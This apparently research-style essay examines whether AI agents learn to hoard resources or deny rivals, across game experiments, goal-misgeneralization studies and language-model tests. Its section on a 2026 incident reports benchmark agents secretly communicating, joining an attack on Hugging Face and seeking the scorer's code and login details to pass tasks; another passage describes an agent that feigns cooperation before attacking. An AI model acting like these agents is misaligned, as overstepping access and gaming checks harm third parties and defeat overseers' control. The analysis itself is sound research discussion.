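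Attacking could still gain a player points in the new version. If a player gives up 2 points to keep one extra unit for two years, then uses it to take an undefended centre and holds that centre for six years, it gains 4 points overall. The other player's loss of 6 points earns it nothing. Mukobi and colleagues built an agent to exploit this. It played like GPT-4 until the others had disarmed or three years had passed, then switched to a policy trained by reinforcement learning for the standard game. Once it held more than ten centres, or two years were left, it disarmed and collected points. A single such agent among seven players could benefit at the others' expense.

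The language models therefore passed up a profitable form of denial. They kept attributing peaceful motives to the attacker long after it had attacked them. Their restraint is weak evidence of what the rules reward, because an agent that followed the rewards more closely would have attacked. In a simplified version of the game, Mukobi and colleagues proved that lasting peace can be stable when the other players can punish an attacker. Peace can break down if everyone disarms two years before the end, because there may not be enough time left to retaliate.

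Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) found in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* that language models also tended to cooperate over several rounds when the game was not zero-sum. They caution that the results depend on the prompt and the model.

Training can remove this tendency. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train several open models, rewarding each agent only for its own score. They tried three games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma with its name removed and its choices relabelled A and B so that models could not just recall the well-known answer. In all three, the agents' average rewards settled at the level that greedy play produces.

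In one of the games, two players divide hats, books and balls that they may value differently. If together they claim more of an item than there is, the game divides it in proportion to their claims. Suppose there are ten hats, worth 1 point each to Red and 10 each to Blue. If Red claims none, Blue can have all ten. If both claim all ten, each gets five, so Red gains 5 points and Blue loses 50. Red doesn't benefit from Blue's loss, but it has no immediate reason to ask for less. The loss is a side effect of Red taking something it values little, much as in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model. Over repeated rounds, Blue could respond by claiming things that Red values, but agents trained with the ordinary method did not learn to use that threat to secure cooperation.

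Piche and colleagues also tried a training method that weighs the other agent's interests according to how well its own side has done. Agents trained this way cooperated with willing partners and punished greedy ones. A game that rewards agents only for their own score can therefore produce either outcome, and here the learning method determined which.

### Scarcity and trade outside games

Whether agents outside games would behave like those in Gathering depends partly on how often real resources are scarce in the way the game's apples can be. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* argues that zero-sum games are rare, and very few of the 1,000 two-player games it generated at random came close to having a fixed total payoff. Denial need not be rare, though, because agents in Gathering, which isn't zero-sum, attacked when apples were scarce and rivals were easy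 to remove.

With some real resources, it is hard to keep others out, and whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest. Perolat and colleagues mention fisheries, groundwater, grazing land and access to geosynchronous orbit. Fishing communities have sometimes set up territories, and so have volunteers in laboratory versions of the apple game. According to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), most groups of language model agents in an earlier test called GovSim failed to preserve a renewable resource they shared.

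Piche and colleagues describe web crawlers that competed to collect AI training data from small code-hosting sites and sent so many requests that some of the sites went down. This could have happened without any crawler trying to shut the others out.

The apple games leave out most of the ways people avoid these outcomes. Perolat and colleagues point out that people bargain, build agreement and appeal to local officials, and that their agents can do none of this. Agents in Gathering can't buy apples from each other or agree to take turns, so an agent can get more than its share only by picking faster or removing its rival.

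Trade can make denial the worse choice even when planks are scarce. In the own-score version of the yard, blocking the gate gained Red five planks and lost it three, a net gain of two. If Blue offers Red three planks for the use of a cart that Red doesn't need, trading is better than blocking, even though x is still greater than c. Denial has to beat the best peaceful option as well as doing nothing. Blocking the gate might also lose Red later deals with Blue, and a court could fine it. All of these make denial less attractive without changing how much Red wants planks.

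The formula still applies if c includes the value of the trade that Red gives up, but that value depends on Blue having something to offer and on someone enforcing the agreement. A much stronger agent may be able to take what it would otherwise have to trade for. In the new version of Diplomacy, one agent could still profit by attacking neighbours that had disarmed, even though players could exchange three rounds of messages each turn.

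Trade can also create a reason to hoard. If Red buys every plank in the yard, the planks beyond the five it needs are useless for its own raft, but Blue cannot build without them and may pay a high price. If Blue could buy from a second seller or get wood from a nearby forest, Red's extra planks would mostly be a waste of money.

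## Does the same behaviour appear when the goal changes?

To test whether hoarding and denial serve many goals, an experimenter would keep the game the same, change what earns reward, and train a new agent each time, because an agent trained on an earlier goal might keep collecting out of habit. If Red hoards planks whether it earns points for crossing the river, building a hut or lighting a signal fire, then planks are useful in Bostrom's sense, at least in that yard. If Red hoards them only when it needs a raft, then it does so because of that particular goal.

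The closest experiments to this concern staying alive and beating an opponent, not collecting things.

### Agents rewarded for surprise

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, without using the games' scores. They gave each agent a second neural network that predicted what would happen next from the current screen and the agent's action. The agent's reward at each step was the size of the prediction error:

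r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here x is the current screen, a the action and x′ the next screen. φ is a network that reduces a screen to a list of numbers, and f is the prediction of that list. The predictor keeps learning, so the agent eventually earns little reward for places it has often visited.

Most of the agents' game scores rose during training anyway. With one choice of φ, the curious agent outscored a randomly acting one in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, a long run of hits leaves a complicated, hard-to-predict pattern, so the curious agent collected points as a by-product.

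The agents also learned to avoid dying. Researchers can build this in by accident if training treats death as the end of all reward, because any agent that earns positive reward then has a reason to stay alive. Burda and colleagues note that a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough to get a high score in Breakout, and that an agent with negative rewards would try to end the game as quickly as possible. They therefore removed the signal that marks the end of a game. After dying, the agent returned to the start, which it had seen many times and could predict well.

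Suppose the unexplored parts of a game give an agent 1 point of curiosity reward per step, the opening gives 0.1, and an agent that dies needs 100 steps to get back to the unexplored parts. With a discount rate (γ) of 0.99, an agent that stays alive can expect a total of 100, and one that dies now about 43. But if the agent is stuck in a room where it can predict everything, it does better by dying. Burda and colleagues write that death is "to be avoided only if it is boring".

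Survival therefore helped with a goal that had nothing to do with the score, even though death no longer cut off future reward. The result still depends on how the games work, since a game in which dying opened a new level would have taught the agents to die. The evidence also covers only two goals, and Burda and colleagues suggest that these are related because game designers guide players through a game, so seeing new things and making progress often coincide. They don't always, and in Atlantis and Ice Hockey the curious agents did worse than random play.

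Burda and colleagues ran 2,048 copies of Super Mario Bros. at once, and the curious agent reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses, the strong enemies that guard the end of some levels. The researchers didn't reward it for defeating them. It presumably fought them because a boss blocks the way to screens the agent hasn't seen. This is the nearest thing to denial in the study, though a boss is a scripted obstacle with no goals of its own.

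A curious agent does not always explore, either. The researchers put a television in a maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. The agents could never predict the next channel, so they kept earning reward by watching. They also earned a reward for reaching a distant room, but they took far longer to learn to reach it when the television was in the maze. Like the NetHack agents that stayed in the early levels killing monsters, they had a steady source of reward nearby and less reason to go elsewhere.

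### Pong without a score

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, and a player scores when the other misses. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), an agent trained in the usual way beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. When the researchers measured which parts of the screen affected the agent's choices, they found that little besides its own paddle did. The agent was apparently exploiting how predictable the game was, although at first it had seemed to be luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top.

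Burda and colleagues rewarded both players for curiosity instead of score. The rallies grew so long that they broke the software running the game, and the background colours began to change at random. This is probably for the same reason as survival, since a missed ball leads to another familiar serve. A curious player gains nothing from winning the point and loses the rest of the rally, so it benefits from an opponent who returns the ball.

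This comparison is flawed because a single network controlled both paddles, so there was no real rival to beat. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues avoided this problem in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) by training a separate network for each paddle and changing only the reward scheme. With competitive rewards, the agents learned to score efficiently. With collaborative rewards, they learned to keep the ball in play for as long as possible. The researchers also tracked how behaviour changed between the two schemes.

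Surviving therefore helped agents both score points and satisfy curiosity, but beating the other player helped only with scoring. The rules do explain the behaviour in Pong, because the agents tried to win only when the scoring rewarded it. However, Pong gives an agent no other reason to act against its opponent, since there is nothing to collect and missing a ball does not leave a player weaker for the next one. In Gathering, a rival takes apples that the agent could have had. Pong therefore can't show whether agents with different goals would learn to cut off a rival who was in their way.

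### Rewarding an agent for having more, or less

Turner worked through an example that is closer to hoarding. Suppose an agent playing StarCraft II is rewarded at the end of the match according to what it holds:

reward = w₁ × minerals + w₂ × gas

The opponent's strategy and the training method stay fixed, and only the weights w₁ and w₂ change. Turner's other example uses Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and build with them. The reward there depends on how much iron ore and coal is in chests within 100 blocks of the starting point after two in-game days. Turner did not train agents for either case, so the table gives his reasoning rather than experimental results.

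| Weights | StarCraft II | Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| All zero | Learns nothing and soon loses | Learns nothing |
| All negative | Gets rid of its resources and stops mining, after which losing the match costs it nothing | Stores nothing in the chests and learns little else |
| At least one positive | Gathers as much of that resource as it can and stays in the match | Tends to stay alive, if it learns well enough |

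These goals are more realistic than those in the counting theorem, which lets every state have its own unrelated reward. Turner pointed out that people reward agents for things they can observe, such as points or touchdowns, and that most rearrangements of rewards across states produce goals nobody would write down, so he rearranged the weights instead. Swapping weights of 2 and −1 changes which resource the agent is rewarded for gathering, but either way it gathers something and has to survive to do so.

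However, this method can't compare agents rewarded for having resources with agents penalised for having them, because rearranging two negative weights never produces a positive one. How common gathering is therefore depends on how often designers penalise having resources. Designers don't choose the signs of weights at random, but if each weight were equally likely to be positive or negative, three quarters of goals would include a positive weight with two resources, and 31 out of 32 would with five.

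The resources in these examples are part of the score, so the rules reading also predicts that agents will gather them. A better test mixes positive and negative weights. Suppose minerals held at the end add 2 points each and gas held at the end subtracts 1. Many of the game's stronger units require gas, so if the opponent is about to attack, the agent may do best to mine gas, spend it on soldiers and finish with none. It would then be gathering a resource that its reward function penalises.

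One commenter on Turner's examples objected to the all-negative case, arguing that if two StarCraft players were each trying to end up with fewer resources, each would want to destroy the other to stop it interfering. Turner replied that he had assumed a fixed opponent. He also expected that a player could quickly spend everything on units, and that the opponent could not then force it to acquire more.

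The commenter agreed that this was true of an ordinary match, where building one or two units would use up the starting money. But they asked what would happen if players began with far more. Spending it all would take time, and an opponent could interfere, so a player might do best to control the opponent first and then get rid of its own resources safely. Even a player with no opponent would have a reason to put up more buildings, to spend faster.

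Suppose the yard holds 1,000 planks, and Red loses a point for each one still there after 200 steps. If Red throws one plank into the river per step, 800 will be left. If it first spends 20 steps building a cart that carries ten planks per step, it can clear the yard by step 120. So even when the goal is to have fewer planks, Red scores better by acquiring a cart first.

Another commenter doubted that players would interfere with each other in this way, because destroying an opponent would reduce its resources to zero, which is its goal. To harm such an opponent, a player would have to keep it from getting rid of its resources.

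Turner accepted that some conceivable games might reward power-seeking even with negative weights, but he held to his conclusion for StarCraft as people actually play it, and he seems to be right about that game. The commenter's point is more useful for the general argument, because it shows that an agent whose goal is to have less can still have a reason to build up, depending on how hard it is to get rid of things and whether anyone can interfere.

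### Chess played to lose

People already play a game, losing chess (also called antichess), in which both sides want fewer pieces. The first player to lose all their pieces or have no legal move wins. A player who can capture must capture, and the king is an ordinary piece. A related game, losers chess, keeps the rules about check, and a player wins by being checkmated or by having only a king left.

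Good players of these games don't give their pieces away as quickly as they can, as they would if pieces were valuable only because ordinary chess rewards checkmate. According to GNU's *Losers Chess*, the player who starts with more and stronger pieces is more likely to win. Lichess' *Losers Chess Basics Part 2* similarly says that when each side has a blocked pawn, the side with more queens and rooks usually wins.

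The same holds in antichess. According to an introduction on the online chess site Lichess, the queen is most powerful in the middle of the game, and giving it up too early is wasteful. In *Strategies in Antichess*, cFlour describes simply looking for ways to give pieces away as the beginner's strategy.

Pieces keep their value in these games because captures are compulsory. A player with a mobile piece can choose when to force the opponent to take it, while a player with few moves left has much less control. Players therefore often keep their strong pieces until late and then give them up, because the pieces are only a means to winning and stop being useful before the game ends.

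The best opening move also fits this pattern. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Losing Chess*, Mark Watkins finished a proof in 2016 that White can force a win by moving the pawn in front of the king one square. That move does not immediately offer a piece for capture, and it opens lines for the queen and a bishop. This is only weak evidence about material, because the proof shows that the move wins but not why.

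These games also support the commenter who expected players to fight over having less. GNU describes a way to win when the opponent has only a king and pawns. The player blocks one of the pawns, avoids attacking it, and uses strong pieces to drive the opposing king towards their own pawns. The opponent needs to lose the blocked pawn but can't. The player is still denying the opponent something, in this case a way to lose material.

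However, losing chess isn't a clean test of convergence, because it makes captures compulsory as well as changing the goal. If captures were optional, an opponent could refuse to take a piece, and a queen would be much less useful. These games are also still zero-sum, so both readings predict that players will restrict their opponents. And the evidence is advice from human players, not the behaviour of trained agents. Still, the advice counts against the idea that material is useful only to someone who wants to deliver checkmate.

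### What the Hugging Face agents were after

With language models, an experimenter can change the goal by changing the instructions. A case from July 2026 involved agents with many different tasks, though nobody had planned it as an experiment. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden string of text from a program by exploiting a particular flaw in it. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

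Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined why the agents did it. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers took 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and used AI to label the reason or reasons each gave in its written reasoning.

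| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to its task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program in its task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main reason for about 60 per cent was to understand the scorer or get its source code, and for about 30 per cent it was to find solutions or other agents' records. These figures are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, did the labelling, and the investigators did not have time to check it closely.

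Many agents were interested in the scorer because their tasks could not be solved in the intended way. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs can't be exploited as intended. The agents had found another way to work out the hidden strings, but they wrongly expected the scorer to read their records and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They therefore had a reason to learn how the scorer worked. This fits the rules reading well, since the agents were doing what they thought would earn a pass.

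Cotra draws a broader conclusion from the same evidence, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the agents did many things for "instrumental convergence-type reasons", without a specific idea of how those things would help them cheat. For example, they worked hard to get better internet access and described such improvements as generally useful to the group. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) adds that agents often tried to improve the group's abilities even when this did not help with their own task.

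The two accounts are compatible, and Cotra helped to write both. The table supports her to some extent, because 66 agents showed a broader interest in infrastructure or login details and 44 were exploring opportunistically. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something interesting. This is the closest the incident comes to hoarding, since the agents were collecting access without a specific use for it. But it is hard to say how much access is more than a task requires when the task is impossible. An agent with an impossible task has no clear point at which to stop, like Bostrom's agent that kept checking its paperclips.

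The incident is weaker evidence of convergence than the variety of tasks suggests. The agents were working on different programs, but they were all trying to pass the same kind of scorer. They also influenced one another. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during one stretch of the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. That looks partly like following a crowd, so it isn't evidence that hundreds of agents independently concluded that access was useful.

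Training also complicates the explanation. Cotra said OpenAI had reported that some training runs reinforced attempts to get around restrictions, and that training also seems to have reinforced the use of improvised message boards. She argued that training could not have reinforced the whole plan directly, because the agents had never done anything like it before. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, written before the METR findings, argues that training on task success teaches a model to want several things, including success at the current task, the kinds of action that worked before, and abilities that make it more successful in general.

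On that account, the agents would have sought general abilities partly because doing so had earned reward in training. We can't use their written reasoning to distinguish this from working out anew that more access would be useful, since an agent could give the same reason in either case.

The agents did very little to cut one another off. They shared discoveries freely, and some risked failing their own tasks to learn things that would help the rest. Unlike an apple, information about the scorer isn't used up when another agent has it, so an agent gained nothing by withholding it. Patel suggested that earlier training might have rewarded agents as a group. Cotra replied that developers could choose that or the opposite, and that game-playing AIs become skilled by training against each other.

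The only hint of denial came in a case where sharing had a downside. An agent that had found a useful method considered keeping it from the others until it had got what it wanted, because someone might shut the method off if many agents rushed to use it.

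## Does the behaviour continue when it stops paying?

When researchers change the goal, they train a new agent each time. To look for a lasting disposition to hoard or deny, an experimenter has to keep the trained agent and change its situation so that the behaviour no longer raises its score. Suppose Red has learned to pile up planks and still does so when it has nothing left to build. The current scoring can't explain this, but the scoring used in training still might.

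### Keys and chests

The best-known test of this kind is the experiment with keys that Ngo and colleagues cite, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). An agent moved through computer-generated mazes containing keys and chests. It picked up keys by walking over them and used up one key to open each chest it reached. Opening a chest earned reward, but collecting a key did not.

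During training, the mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. The test reversed the ratio, which made half the keys useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it headed for the icons in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already held, and spent the rest of the game trying to reach them, leaving chests unopened.

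This is hoarding, since the surplus keys had no use. The agent often lost fairly little by it, because its discount factor (γ) was 0.999, so a 70-step detour on the way to a chest cuts the value of opening it by only about 7 per cent. The loss is much larger when the game ends before the agent reaches the chest. The agent's average reward was much lower in the test mazes than in the training mazes, but Langosco and colleagues don't count the surplus keys, so it is hard to say how much of the drop came from collecting them.

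Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the game with fixed numbers of keys and chests. Ordinary mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and key-rich mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent can open at most three chests in either kind, though the chests in key-rich mazes tend to be further away. They mixed key-rich mazes into the training set in proportions from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the agents only on key-rich mazes. With ordinary training, agents kept collecting too many keys until about 10 per cent of the training mazes were key-rich.

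Many key-rich mazes may have been needed because training never reaches the perfect policy and can leave a small enough loss of reward uncorrected. Suppose that fetching every key halves an agent's reward in a key-rich maze. If one training maze in a hundred is key-rich, an agent that fetches every key everywhere loses only 0.5 per cent of its average reward. If one in ten is key-rich, it loses 5 per cent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still count as good enough if the share of levels where that goal loses reward is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates.

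Another training method picks the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. When the best score was calculated exactly, the most flexible version of the method largely prevented over-collecting, even when only one maze in 100,000 was key-rich. When the method had to estimate the best score from the agent's own past results, it did worse in this game than ordinary training. If an agent has never done well in a key-rich maze, its past results don't show that a higher score is possible.

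### Habit, disposition or incompetence

The key collector fits the literal definition of a standing disposition, but the agent had no chance to learn during the test. A commuter who drives up to a closed road on the first morning hasn't shown any special attachment to the route. The key collecting would be stronger evidence of a disposition if it continued after the agent had time to adapt.

A habit, in this sense, is a rule that fitted the training mix and would fade with further experience. A standing disposition strong enough to matter for the argument about AI risk would survive that experience, or would appear in new tasks where it had never earned a reward. An incompetent agent, by contrast, doesn't steadily pursue anything. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent when its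 view was turned upside down.

Langosco and colleagues propose a way to measure whether an agent has failed through incompetence or by pursuing the wrong goal. They ask whether a path through a grid is better predicted by assuming that the mover is heading for a particular square or that it is reacting by fixed rules to whatever is in front of it. They tried this on paths they had scripted. The probability that the mover was heading for a square was 0.9999 for a path that led to the goal's former location, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random unless it happened to cross a memorised route.

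But the measure can't distinguish a habit from a disposition, since both look purposeful. The researchers also say the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in large environments.

The evidence suggests that the agent over-collected keys out of habit. It could navigate and open chests, so it wasn't incompetent, and training on enough key-rich mazes got rid of the over-collecting. The agent also chased icons of keys it already held, which is hard to explain if it was gathering keys as a reserve. It seems to have learned, at least in part, to go towards things that look like keys.

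### Shields, trees and a bad guide

In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent collects apples on a 14 × 14 grid while five monsters chase it. The agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point each time it collides with a monster, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The agent can carry up to ten shields. Picking one up earns nothing, and shields are useless once the monsters are gone.

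Some agents trained on 25-step games, where monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test games, these agents usually destroyed the monsters but kept collecting shields, and they ended with fewer apples than agents trained on long games. Agents trained on 100-step games had met stretches without monsters. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. Both groups had the same reward function, so the length of the training games accounts for the difference.

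The agents from the short games adjusted somewhat. They took some apples and did not collect shields at every opportunity. Shah and colleagues place the agents' behaviour on a spectrum between wanting shields only when there are monsters and always preferring shields to apples.

Their tree-cutting game is different because the agent never stops learning. It earns 1 point for each tree it cuts down, and with n trees left on a grid that holds ten, the chance of a new one appearing is

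0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11)

with a minimum of one in a million. Taking that as the chance at each step, the formula gives the following waits.

| Trees left | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 29 per cent | 3.5 steps |
| 5 | 22 per cent | 4.5 steps |
| 1 | 9 per cent | 12 steps |
| 0 | 0.0001 per cent | 1 million steps |

An agent that cuts the last tree earns one point and then next to nothing for a very long time. At first the agent rarely managed to cut anything, and the grid usually stayed full. Its score rose as it got better at cutting, and then it cut down every tree in most of the 256 copies of the game running. After a long period of almost no reward, it learned to leave the trees alone when only one to three remained. Eventually it cut very little unless there were at least seven. When the researchers set the minimum chance of regrowth to zero, the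 agent wiped out the trees and never recovered.

This shows how a behaviour can outlast its usefulness, though it isn't hoarding, because trees are a scored resource and the agent didn't keep them. Until the agent's score first peaked, cutting faster had always raised it, and nothing in the agent's experience distinguished cutting trees from cutting them at a rate the forest could sustain. Competition can't explain the result, because this agent had no rival to take what it left, unlike the agents that stripped the shared apple orchard.

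It is also the only one of these experiments in which the agent could keep learning after the behaviour was no longer rewarded, and the behaviour stopped, as a habit should. An agent can still do a lot of damage before it learns to stop, and if nothing regrows, that damage can't be undone.

An agent that has finished learning may keep up a behaviour that loses points even when it can observe its own reward. Shah and colleagues tested an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing points, although it could observe its past reward. Following had worked so well in training that the agent apparently never learned to use that information.

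### How a means can become an end

In all these games the reward function was correct, and the problem was what the agent learned from it. A reward function can also be wrong because it treats a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies this problem in reward functions learned from people's choices. Typically, a person picks the better of two short clips of behaviour, and an algorithm infers a reward function that would explain the choices.

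People judge a clip partly by where it is leading. Someone who wants Red to cross the river will prefer a clip of Red picking up a plank to one of Red standing still. The usual algorithm wrongly assumes that this choice reflects only the reward within the clip, so it gives planks a reward of their own. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps by their long-run value, and the comparisons link all the states, the algorithm learns a reward function equal to long-run value plus a constant. This means that the more useful a state is, the more it is rewarded in itself.

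Even a little of this mixing can be harmful, as the paper's three-state example shows. In the "common state", the agent gets 0 points per step, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. Leaving takes it to the "instrumental goal", where it loses 1 point per step. There it can stay or move to the "terminal goal", which gives it M points and returns it to the common state.

Let M be 20 and ε be 1/100. Going round the loop takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst result possible. Now let the learned reward be

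(1 − β) × true reward + β × long-run value

where β (beta) is the degree of mixing. Long-run value here means how much more a perfect player would eventually collect by starting in that state instead of the common one.

| State | True reward | Long-run value | Learned reward at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 18.6 | 0.96 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.8 | 19.98 |

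The learned reward is still about twenty times higher for the terminal goal than for the instrumental one. But the agent can collect 0.96 per step by staying at the instrumental goal, and only about 0.21 per step by going round the loop. An agent that maximises the learned reward will therefore stay there forever, losing one point of true reward at each step. With these numbers, this happens once β exceeds about 6 per cent. When M is large and ε is small, the threshold is roughly 1/M + ε, so it approaches zero as the final prize gets bigger and rarer.

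Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make an environment vulnerable: the agent can't reach the rewarding state often, and it can return as often as it likes to a useful state that gives little or no reward. Strategy games partly share both features, because a player wins a match only once but can mine ore throughout it. Their real example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. When an agent was trained on a reward function learned from people, it stayed on the top rung.

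The proof covers only the three-state example, and the researchers acknowledge that their definition of mixing is probably too strict for real systems. Mixing doesn't always lead to disaster. OpenAI Five's designers deliberately rewarded the agent for gold, a means to winning, and it won nearly all its games.

This account also supports the rules reading more than it might seem to. The agent on the ladder is still earning reward, even though its behaviour no longer succeeds by the standards of the people who supplied the choices. If a game agent hoarded for this reason, its designers could find the cause by looking at the reward function.

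Keys themselves earned no reward in the keys and chests game. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was an easier goal to learn, because an agent meets keys more often than it gets to open chests, and in training the two went together. It is less clear whether the agent came to value keys for themselves. In a related game, the agent had one network that chose actions and another that predicted future reward. The predicted reward was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, where the reward had always been in training. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent walked through it in all 114 cases, leaving the spot its predictions rated highest. When the two networks disagree like this, there is no simple answer to what goal the agent has learned.

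### Would a language model make the mistake?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad contrasts the key collector with language models and adds that such errors become rarer as systems meet a wider range of situations. The experiments partly support this claim, since more varied training did remove the surplus keys and shields.

He also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would collect keys without opening chests. It answered that hoarding unused keys would be counterproductive because the game gave points for chests. But this was an easier problem than the trained agent's, because GPT-4o treated the scoring as known, while the agent had to infer it from experience. The agent also did open chests, but it collected too many keys first.

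Shah and colleagues tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten worked examples in which a computer evaluated sums such as x + y − 3 and had to ask for the values of the two unknowns first. The instructions said that the computer gives the answer when it knows all the values. But when given a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher tended to ask what 6 was before answering.

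This is limited evidence, though, because Gopher is an old model and learned the pattern from ten examples in its prompt rather than from long training with rewards. But it could clearly do the arithmetic, so the problem wasn't simple inability.

Greater ability may not help in the way Thorstad expects, either. Ngo and colleagues imagine an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and estimating how good those results are. Better predictions make the agent less clumsy, but if its estimates overrate keys, they also make it better at collecting keys.

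A more direct test is to tell a language model how much is enough. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) did this with long tasks in which a model had to keep one or more quantities at a target level, or balance objectives that had no upper limit. The targets follow the biological idea of homeostasis, in which too little or too much of something harms the body. An earlier summary by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, presents the work as a check on whether the old worry about agents that maximise without limit still applies to language models. Many people assume that it doesn't, because these models predict text and are not built to maximise a score.

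Suppose Red is told to keep five planks in store. At each step it uses one plank and loses a point for every plank above or below five. Adding one plank per step keeps the score at 0. If Red adds two per step, it will have fifteen planks after ten steps and be losing ten points per step. Anyone reading the scores would stop adding planks. Pihlakas and Kuriakose report that language models sometimes fail at similar tasks like runaway optimisers, continuing to increase a quantity while the feedback turns negative.

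This is closer to hoarding than anything in Vending-Bench, where the aim was to have more money. Here the instructions set a limit, so anything beyond it is surplus, and the current scoring can't explain why a model would exceed it. But not every run failed, and the failures have several possible causes.

One possible explanation is that the model loses track of the task over a long record, which would be incompetence. But it would then undershoot about as often as it overshoots, so failures that are mostly overshoots need some further explanation. Another possibility is that the model copies itself. Language models continue the text in front of them, so a page of entries that all read "add two planks" makes another such entry likely. The model would have formed this habit within the task, not in training, and would presumably show it just as readily if it were adding something worthless.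 A third possibility is that training on tasks where more was better has left models with a general tendency towards more, which would be the closest thing to a lasting disposition in any of these experiments. Overshooting alone doesn't distinguish this from self-copying, because both would make the total keep rising in the same way.

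## An experiment that would tell the readings apart

Each experiment described so far varied one or two things and kept the rest as the game set them. Gathering varied scarcity but always rewarded agents for apples, and the maze of keys and chests had no rival agent. Researchers have tried most parts of a fuller test separately, but nobody seems to have combined them. A small foraging world with two agents would be enough to do so.

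### The world and its settings

Red and Blue move around a grid with keys, chests and a gate. An agent picks up a key by stepping onto it and uses up one key to open a chest. Keys never break, and agents can't take keys from each other. Red can also lock the gate to keep Blue out, which takes three steps. An agent earns 10 points for opening a chest and loses 1 point for every step. It can end its own game at any time, after which it loses no more points.

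The experimenter varies four settings:

- Keys earn 2 points each when an agent picks them up, or they earn nothing.
- Red's reward is its own score minus λ times Blue's score, with λ at 1 or 0.
- Keys are scarce, or so plentiful that neither agent runs short.
- After training, every chest goes on paying, or only the first one an agent opens does.

The first three settings stay fixed while an agent trains, which gives eight training worlds. Testing each trained agent with and without the cap on chests gives sixteen combinations.

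The experimenter should write the reward function by hand, because one learned from people's judgements can reward a means to the goal without anyone noticing. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent trained on such a reward in the Atari game Private Eye. It kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and it was apparently rewarded for almost catching him. If keys earned hidden reward, the test with unscored keys would be invalid.

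A few values of λ between 0 and 1 would also help, because behaviour doesn't always change gradually with the scoring. In Pong, Tampuu and colleagues kept the penalty for missing the ball at −1 and lowered the reward for getting it past the opponent in steps from +1 to −1. Rallies averaged about 7 hits at +1, 4 at 0 and 6 at −0.5, then jumped to about 410 at −0.75. Testing only +1 and −1 would not have shown where the change happened.

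### Many goals and many seeds

The agents also need a variety of goals. Suppose an agent can earn the 10 points by opening a chest, unlocking a door, freeing a caged bird or stepping onto a marked square, and only the first three require a key. Each agent's goal is then a set of weights on these four. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) describes agents on an 11 × 11 grid whose rewards for four objects were drawn at random. The draw put nearly all the weight on one object, so each agent effectively pursued a single thing. A more even draw would also produce agents with mixed goals, which are closer to the agents Thorstad has in mind.

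The experimenter chose these four goals, so the fact that three of them need a key is not evidence of anything. The experimenter should therefore report the results for each goal separately.

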